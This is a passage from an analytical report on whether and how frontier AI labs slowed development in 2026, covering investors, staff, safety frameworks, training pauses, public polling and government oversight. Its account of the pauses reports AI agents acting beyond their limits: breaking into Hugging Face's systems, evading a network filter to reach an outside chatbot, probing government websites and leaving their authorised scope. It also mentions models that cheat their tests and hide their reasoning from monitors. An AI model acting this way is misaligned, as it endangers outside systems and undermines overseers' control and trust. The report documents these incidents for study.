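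The OpenAI Foundation has more direct formal power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, this nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds the models. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also require safeguards, including blocking a model's release. Blocking a release would not necessarily halt training, and OpenAI described its 2026 pauses as company decisions rather than committee orders. Neither the Trust nor the Foundation has publicly used its powers to slow research, so neither meets the last part of the test.

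### Investors and the compute bill

Ordinary shareholders in Anthropic cannot order or forbid a slowdown. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that all the shares on sale to the public carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, slightly less than the founders hold. Google and Amazon, which have invested billions in Anthropic and sell it computing power, receive shares without ordinary votes.

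Investors can still influence a company that needs their money, but Anthropic needs it less than it used to. Mowshowitz reports that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing brought in another $81 billion.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are a heavier constraint. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, found in a draft of the filing that the company had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Most of these deals cannot be cancelled, and Anthropic owes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly, the $450 billion alone comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's $35 billion revenue in the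 twelve months to September, although almost half of that revenue came in the last three months.

These contracts make idle chips expensive, but an executive who halts a training run can earn money by using the chips to serve customers. Over several years the pressure is harder to escape, because the company has to keep revenue growing to pay its bills, and customers can leave for a better model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors in a filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

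Some evidence suggests that investors have applied pressure directly. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relayed a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another investor defended them as credible. The evidence from share prices is less clear. Anthropic's stock rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei publicised the delay to his next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it at the close. The rise therefore does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, though it is hard to reconcile with a belief that they would severely punish one.

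### Staff

Employees have no vote on training runs, but 2023 showed how much a lab depends on them. For a while, though, employees who wanted more caution had little success. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on the risks of very powerful models, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The following month, nine current and former OpenAI employees called for better protection for whistleblowers. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) reported that several more supported them anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose job was to make sure that very capable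 AI benefits everyone.

By the summer, staff who wanted a slower pace could say so openly. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day later. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

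The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point. Both companies could therefore support the statement without changing their training schedules, and when a chief executive signs alongside his employees, they are not making a demand of him. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that survival required coordination to slow the race (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

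In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". PBS reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026), which draws on a dozen employees at several labs, reports that one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". Six people said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. The companies had several reasons to hesitate. They feared that agreeing with each other to slow down might break antitrust law, both were planning to sell shares, and Chinese developers had competitive models.

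Within days Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his first essay in favour of a slower pace. The timing suggests that pressure from employees helped. But that pressure cannot have been the only cause, because Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The disagreement then turned to whether the labs should train more capable models at all. On 24 November, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom wanted training to stop. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on its tests and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning from the people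 who monitor them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several employees also thought executives had become "out of touch" with the danger. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

Two dozen anonymous sources show that the argument inside the labs has gone beyond the July statement's modest request, but they are too few to show what most employees think, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300. No large group of staff has publicly threatened to leave together unless its employer slows down, although a threat to leave together brought Altman back within a week.

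### Safety frameworks as limits on speed

A safety framework is a lab's published promise to have certain safeguards in place before it develops or releases a more dangerous model. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other labs followed. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such promises if-then commitments. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then the lab must already have protections against theft and misuse.

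A commitment like this slows a lab only when its safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities. The lab must then wait for the safeguards to catch up.

The labs write these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Karnofsky defends this, arguing that nobody yet knows how to manage the risks well, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them with use. But a lab has the strongest motive to revise a rule when the rule is about to slow it down. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had already replaced the old system, and that its current policy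 did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, argued that the world would be little safer if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead. He also thought a company that stopped training frontier models would lose credibility on risk. But Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* notes that Anthropic says it will keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. It may seldom have such a lead, since Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

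80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to relax its framework's requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Still, under both policies, a company's caution now depends partly on how its least cautious competitor behaves.

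The frameworks explain some of what the labs did in 2026, but not all of it. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic delayed its next model in the autumn, although it had already dropped the pledge that might have required the delay.

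### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Altman said the attack had forced the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning used to prepare models for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

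Anthropic made its changes after its models gained access to outside computer systems during security tests. It later postponed pretraining for its next flagship model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says the pretraining could slip beyond January if the safety work is not ready.

| Slowdown | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who outside could check |
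|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | Fear of misuse | General release | Internal testing and use | February to June | Customers could see that it was not on general sale |
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible hacking ability | Reinforcement learning for release; largest planned run | Security work and safety tests; Astra's release followed in September | Two weeks; large run until 28 August | Outsiders tested Astra; no known check of the pause |
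| Anthropic, August | Models entered outside systems during tests | Some security evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning environments | Other training | Several weeks | METR was on site, but to study the pace of research |
| OpenAI, September | Agent evaded a network filter | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards | No known check |
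| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | October release | Development; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November | Indefinite | Customers could see that it was not on sale |
| Anthropic, next flagship | Higher standards for security and alignment; no incident | Start of pretraining | Smaller research projects and product releases | At least six weeks, from November to January | No known check of the dates |
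| Anthropic, newer models | Weak detection of misuse | General release of some models | Internal use | Until detection improves | Customers can see what is on sale |

Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has delayed a release, but a delay has the least effect on pace. To confirm that a company has halted training, they would need access to its computers or records, and none of the companies has announced such an outside check.

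Anthropic's pretraining delay goes further than most of the others because it affects the most expensive stage of development and the company has also reassigned staff. It transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others are following. That is about 2% of all staff but a larger share of the researchers, and it includes some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

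The delay meets part of the test set by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Amodei is its public face, and it has a rough start, a rough end and a number of weeks. It has no independent observer, and Anthropic has not published a condition for when pretraining may begin. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end either, because OpenAI alone would decide when it was confident enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no lab had yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

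### Can anyone see a pause?

Tech Trenches makes the strongest case for suspicion. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. The company is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it decides when the safety work is good enough. The blog also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before the listing, and that the company's warnings have repeatedly coincided with launches or fundraising. It concedes it cannot prove anyone planned this.

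Tech Trenches also supplies the best reply. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing disclosed a delay of more than a month. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. The blogger therefore believes that Anthropic did delay something. The disclosure also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay in response to Axios's report on its worried staff, which came out a month later.

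Legal liability is a weaker check than it sounds, however, because buyers can recover money only if the shares lose value. If Anthropic had secretly kept training at full speed, its shareholders might well have gained, and they would have had little to sue over. Securities law protects investors against companies that overstate their performance, so it gives the public little assurance that a lab has slowed down as much as it claims. The filing was also vague, since "more than a month" doesn't commit Anthropic to a start date. The January date comes from Amodei's essay, and he has said that this plan may change.

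The filing is good evidence that there was some delay, but it doesn't show how much the delay slowed research. The lab's records of computer use could show this, and the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit might get access to them. However, Mowshowitz argues that the labs have so far not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised.

### Did the measured pace change?

No public measure shows a slowdown. METR found a speed-up even though its stay at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, overlapped with part of the pause in riskier training environments. But neither METR's estimate nor Epoch AI's index could have detected an interruption of a few weeks, because METR compared periods of many months and the index jumps when labs release new models.

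The pretraining delay cannot have shown up yet, because a model that would have started training in November would not have reached the public until well into 2027. Gan's equation for the pace gives a sense of how large the effect might be. In his scenario a lab reaches the end of the capability scale in 18 months and its research capacity doubles every twelve. Suppose the lab stops all capability research for the first six weeks, or 1.5 months, while its stock of chips keeps growing. It must then do the same total amount of research in the time that remains, so the new arrival date T, in months, satisfies

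2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1 + 2^(1.5/12)

The right side is 2.919, which gives T = 18.5 months. A six-week stop delays arrival by a little over two weeks. The delay grows if the stop comes later, when each week of research produces more progress, but it never exceeds six weeks. Anthropic stopped much less than all its research, so its real delay is probably shorter, unless pretraining matters far more than it does in the equation.

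Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This comparison measures how much six weeks matters to Anthropic's position among those labs, but not how it affects the industry's pace. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow development so much that they lost customers.

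## What pace do the public and governments want, and whose wish should count?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The president supports superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, while some members of the Congress that convenes in January 2027 want to ban it. A lab that speeds up or slows down will please some of its overseers and disappoint others.

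### Polls on the speed of AI

A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC institute (AP-NORC) found that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center found nearly the same share in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), and YouGov found a slightly larger one in May (YouGov 2026).

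Other pollsters make people choose between speed and another goal. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep safety rules even if that slows AI development. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers a poll in which people chose between getting AI right and moving fast and making mistakes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a choice between being careful and staying ahead of China. In an older poll, covered in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, people chose only between slowing down and speeding up.

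| Poll | Date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too fast or too slowly | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| Pew | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace; or not sure | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right, 16% not sure |
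| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
| Gallup | Spring 2025 | About 3,100 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | US public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly |
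| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | Mid-2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |

The two-way questions produce bigger majorities partly because they don't let people answer "about right". In Pew's poll, 35% of people answered either "about right" or "not sure". Pew's and AP-NORC's questions are therefore better measures of how many people want a slower pace.

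Polls that ask whether AI is developing too fast don't measure how much slower people want it to go. Someone who answers "too fast" may want another month of safety tests or a permanent ban. Others who give that answer may only mean that the pace surprised them. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 8% thought it was developing more slowly.

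Democrats and Republicans may also be growing further apart in their views. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. The pollsters use different methods, so the gap may not have grown from 5 points to 22. But the president argued against a slowdown in September, and some Republicans may have come to agree with him.

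Pollsters outside the United States have asked about worry more often than about speed. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans were more concerned, as were 16% of South Koreans. British opinion looks closer to American opinion. In January 2025, YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans.

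### When the question mentions China, jobs or medicine

Few Americans accept the warning that opponents of a slowdown usually give, that China would overtake the United States, as a reason to hurry. Only a fifth of the voters in Fox's poll chose rapid development, although the question named China as the reason for it. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute put the China argument to 1,118 Americans in five wordings, and Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that most respondents rejected it each time.

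Americans do care about the contest with China, however. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents generally preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. A country can slow down and still stay ahead only if it has a lead to spare or its rival slows down too. Few Americans believe the United States has such a lead. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% said in June that China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% said the United States was.

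Pew also asked the same 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Overall, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. People aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to call it extremely or very important (56% versus 26%), as were Republicans compared with Democrats (54% versus 34%).

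When people rate several goals, they put competition with China well below safety. In the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

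In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 18% expected it to increase them. In its September survey, concern about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI, and people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But CBS names hope for medical discoveries, along with competition, as a reason so few people want AI stopped altogether.

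These comparisons don't measure how much mentioning China or medicine changes a person's answer, because they are between different polls with different questions. A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning China by asking half the sample a question about speed that mentions it and the other half the same question without the mention.

### People who want a slowdown and use the products

In Pew's February poll, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 49% used chatbots. Because those shares add up to 112%, at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, must belong to both groups. If use and opinion were unrelated, the overlap would be 31% of adults.

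Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older adults do, and in a January poll of voters they were more likely to say AI had helped them (45%) than harmed them (28%), according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026). But they were also the age group most likely to tell Pew that AI would be bad for society. In a survey for Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI, young adults most of all. Even so, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November.

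People's use of today's chatbots does not show that they want stronger ones. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine, so a person could consistently want the benefits of current AI and slower development of the next generation. Some people also use AI because their employer expects it. Others may want a slower pace but keep subscribing, because one customer who cancels loses something useful without changing the pace.

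AI companies use revenue to buy chips, so millions of customers who want a slowdown are helping to finance a faster pace.

### How much voters care

Politicians can ignore what a majority wants on AI if those voters choose candidates based on other issues. After the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove the fewest votes of any issue, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. By party, the figures were 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

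The two results are compatible because Buchanan's figure ranks AI against other issues, whereas voters in the exit poll could call AI a major factor and say the same of housing and health care. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons such as electricity bills and water. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not the most important issue.

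In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) quotes an advocacy group whose own poll found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. We can learn little from that figure, since hardly anyone would ask for a candidate who opposes safety.

Local votes on data centres are stronger evidence, because they had consequences. Mills counts 41 local ballot contests, of which opponents of development won 40, passing 27 measures against data centres and defeating 13 that would have helped to build them. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But these votes were about an input to AI progress, not the pace itself, and a company that loses in one county can build in another.

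Voters who want restraint don't agree on who should impose it. In Fox's December poll, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, the most common answer was "neither", at 39%.

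### What AI researchers want

Researchers have been more divided than the public. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-term future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

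These answers are three years old, and progress sped up in 2024, so "the current rate" is now faster. If the researchers' views have not changed, those who wanted the 2023 rate to continue would now want a slowdown. Together with those who already wanted slower progress, they make up about 62% of the sample, close to the share of the public that wants a slowdown. Most of these researchers did not work at frontier labs, however. More than 1,100 lab employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, but the signers are not a representative sample.

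### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

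The second condition, public buy-in, is unusual because most safety rules would let a company proceed once it had shown that its product was safe. Under this one, the public could still refuse a superintelligence that every expert trusted. But the statement does not define public buy-in. It gives no percentage or procedure, and does not specify whether Americans could consent for everyone else.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 American adults, suggests that the condition was far from met. The institute reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaign group, but its 64% figure is close to the 63% in Vox's September 2023 poll who wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence.

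The statement also doesn't cover the pace of development below superintelligence. Someone could sign it and still want today's models to improve as quickly as possible until they come close to that level.

### What governments want

The Trump administration wants AI to advance quickly and dislikes restraints on it. Trump has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", MeriTalk reports, and he promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September relies mostly on voluntary steps such as internal and external audits but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

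Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Some Democrats want dramatic change. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Others have more modest aims. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. A lab that passed the audits could comply with all of these and still improve its models as fast as it does now.

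Members of Congress therefore disagree about pace, and the majority cannot easily impose its view. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate and that the president can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Some Republicans may help pass AI rules. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, has proposed making developers liable for harm. But members who vote for liability or better cybersecurity do not necessarily want to slow AI development.

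The states are divided too. Several have passed their own AI laws, while Trump has offered to work with any state that wants the industry's money. Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached.

Other governments tend to want more AI at home and some control over its risks. In April 2025 the European Commission set out to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, though the EU also has a law that places safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, argues that industry lobbying, member states and American trade pressure have diluted that law. The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, then published a plan in January 2025 to expand public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030. China has aimed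 since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its more recent plans heavily emphasise spreading AI through the economy, and Chinese officials have warned about losing control of the technology. None of these plans sets a target for how fast the best models should improve.

These positions conflict, so no company can satisfy every overseer. Anthropic's delay to its next flagship model was less than Ansari wants and more than the president has asked of anyone. Critics who think Anthropic should have trained the model on schedule could cite the White House, while those who think it should have stopped altogether could cite the polls. Both could accurately claim that the company had ignored an overseer.

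### Should scientists decide for themselves?

*The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, makes the classic argument for leaving researchers alone. Polanyi compared science to a jigsaw puzzle. If a supervisor divides the pieces among helpers who work separately, they get almost nowhere. If the helpers work in sight of one another, they can respond to each piece the others fit. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results, so Polanyi thought central direction would only hold them back.

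He also thought that nobody could predict what research would be useful for. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded within months.

Frontier AI labs only partly resemble Polanyi's republic. His helpers could all see the puzzle, but labs hide much of their research from rivals. His scientists also chose their own problems, while lab researchers answer to executives who must consider customers and shareholders. His story about 1945 also supports caution, since an overseer may reasonably want more time when even experts can't foresee what a discovery will do. Polanyi's argument is still a good reason for governments not to choose labs' research topics, but it is a much weaker reason not to limit their speed, because a speed limit leaves researchers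 free to decide what to study.

### Informed citizens and people at risk

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offered a democratic alternative in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He imagined a discussion among representatives of every point of view in society. They hear from experts what each line of research might achieve, learn what other people need, and revise their preferences. The experts then estimate each research programme's odds of success, and the representatives choose among the programmes, excluding any that use immoral methods. For Kitcher, a society's research priorities are right if they match what this discussion would have produced, even if it never takes place.

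Kitcher opposed letting a majority of uninformed voters control research, an idea he called vulgar democracy. On his view, the finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast is a reason to start a discussion, but it does not oblige a lab to slow down.

Kitcher's model fits public research well, because a government that pays for research can change what it pays for. AI companies spend private money, but their decisions also affect people who don't own them, which weakens any objection that outsiders should have no say. Governments already decide when private airlines may fly an aircraft and when private drug companies may sell a medicine. A greater obstacle is that Kitcher's representatives depend on experts to tell them what is possible, and many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the labs and cannot speak freely.

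A simpler argument is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them. Robert Goodin defended a broad version of this principle in 2007 and accepted that it could give people a vote on decisions made far outside their country. Robert Nozick had attacked the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that if four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

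Nozick's example shows that being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. It has less force against the narrower claim that people should have a say in decisions that endanger them, because a rejected suitor had no right to what he lost, while a person killed by an AI system had a right to his life. The labs' leaders have themselves described the danger as serious. Amodei, according to AP, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. If he believes that, he would find it hard to argue that the people who would suffer should have no say.

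The argument implies that those people should have a say, but not what they should choose. A patient whose only hope is a drug that better AI might discover also has a great deal at stake, and she may want AI to develop faster. Most of the people at risk live outside the United States and can't vote for the Congress that could bind the American labs. Tran suggests that researchers, lawyers and activists form a coalition to represent the public interest. Such a coalition could make neglected arguments heard, but the public wouldn't have elected its members either.

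Among the overseers, an elected legislature has the best claim to set a binding limit, because it can hear from all these groups and voters can remove its members. Its claim is weaker if it acts on a poll that asked only whether AI was moving too fast.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a practical, if imperfect, version of Kitcher's discussion. The organisers invite people at random and select a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members spend several days or weekends hearing from experts who disagree, questioning them and talking in small groups with a neutral facilitator. They then vote on recommendations and give their reasons.

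In 2019 researchers in England ran a smaller version, called a citizens' jury, on whether it matters more for AI to be accurate or explainable. The most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. Two juries, each of 18 people, spent five days on the question, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. They considered AI that would diagnose strokes, match kidney donors with patients, screen job applicants and select offenders for a rehabilitation scheme.

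The jurors had to choose between accuracy and explainability in AI, whereas a poll would probably have found that people want both. Their choice depended on the use. They preferred accuracy for the two medical systems, even if nobody could explain the result, but thought explanations were at least as important for jobs and criminal justice. Britain's data protection regulator drew on these results in its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI.

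An assembly on the pace of AI could do the same with the answer "too fast". In Gan's scenario, a lab that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research delays the most advanced AI by about four months. Members could decide whether four more months to prepare would be worth delaying medical benefits by as long, and whether their answer would change if China did not slow down. They could also decide which evidence of danger should trigger a slowdown and who should have the power to end it. A legislature could write those answers into law.

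The organisers of a citizens' assembly would have a lot of influence, because they choose the experts and write the questions. If labs could veto the evidence, the members would know little more than poll respondents do. Assemblies are also slow compared with AI progress. France's convention on climate change took about nine months, and at the rate METR measured in January 2026, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double twice in that time.

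A citizens' assembly has no power of its own. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, politicians put the question to a referendum, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to submit the citizens' climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others.

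## What can governments see and stop today?

Unlike citizens' assemblies, which can only advise, governments can give orders. So far, they have mostly required frontier labs to produce documentation. In the United States, no official has a clear legal power to stop a training run, and officials learn about most runs from the company, if at all.

### What outsiders learn at each stage

A lab does not have to tell the US government when it starts training a new model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a scale beyond any model then on sale, along with the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

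The European Union still has a rule of this kind. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meant for the EU market has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training. The company doesn't need permission, so training can continue while the Commission reads the notice.

California has the most demanding rule on developers' internal use of their own models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risk from this use. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the summaries stay confidential.

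Some labs also publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models are safe enough given the safeguards around them. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read more than the public version: five passages Anthropic had removed from it, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic wrote almost all of this material.

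Mowshowitz doubts that legally requiring such reports would do much, because a company could game them if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic already keeps two documents, a compliance framework for SB 53 and the scaling policy it actually works from.

Outsiders learn the most about a model when it is released. SB 53 requires a public report with each new frontier model, and government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models by agreement with the labs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two previously unknown security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access to the product, but it found the flaws in tests that continued after release. The lab is often already training its next model by the time outsiders know this much about the current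 one.

### Two incidents that came to light late

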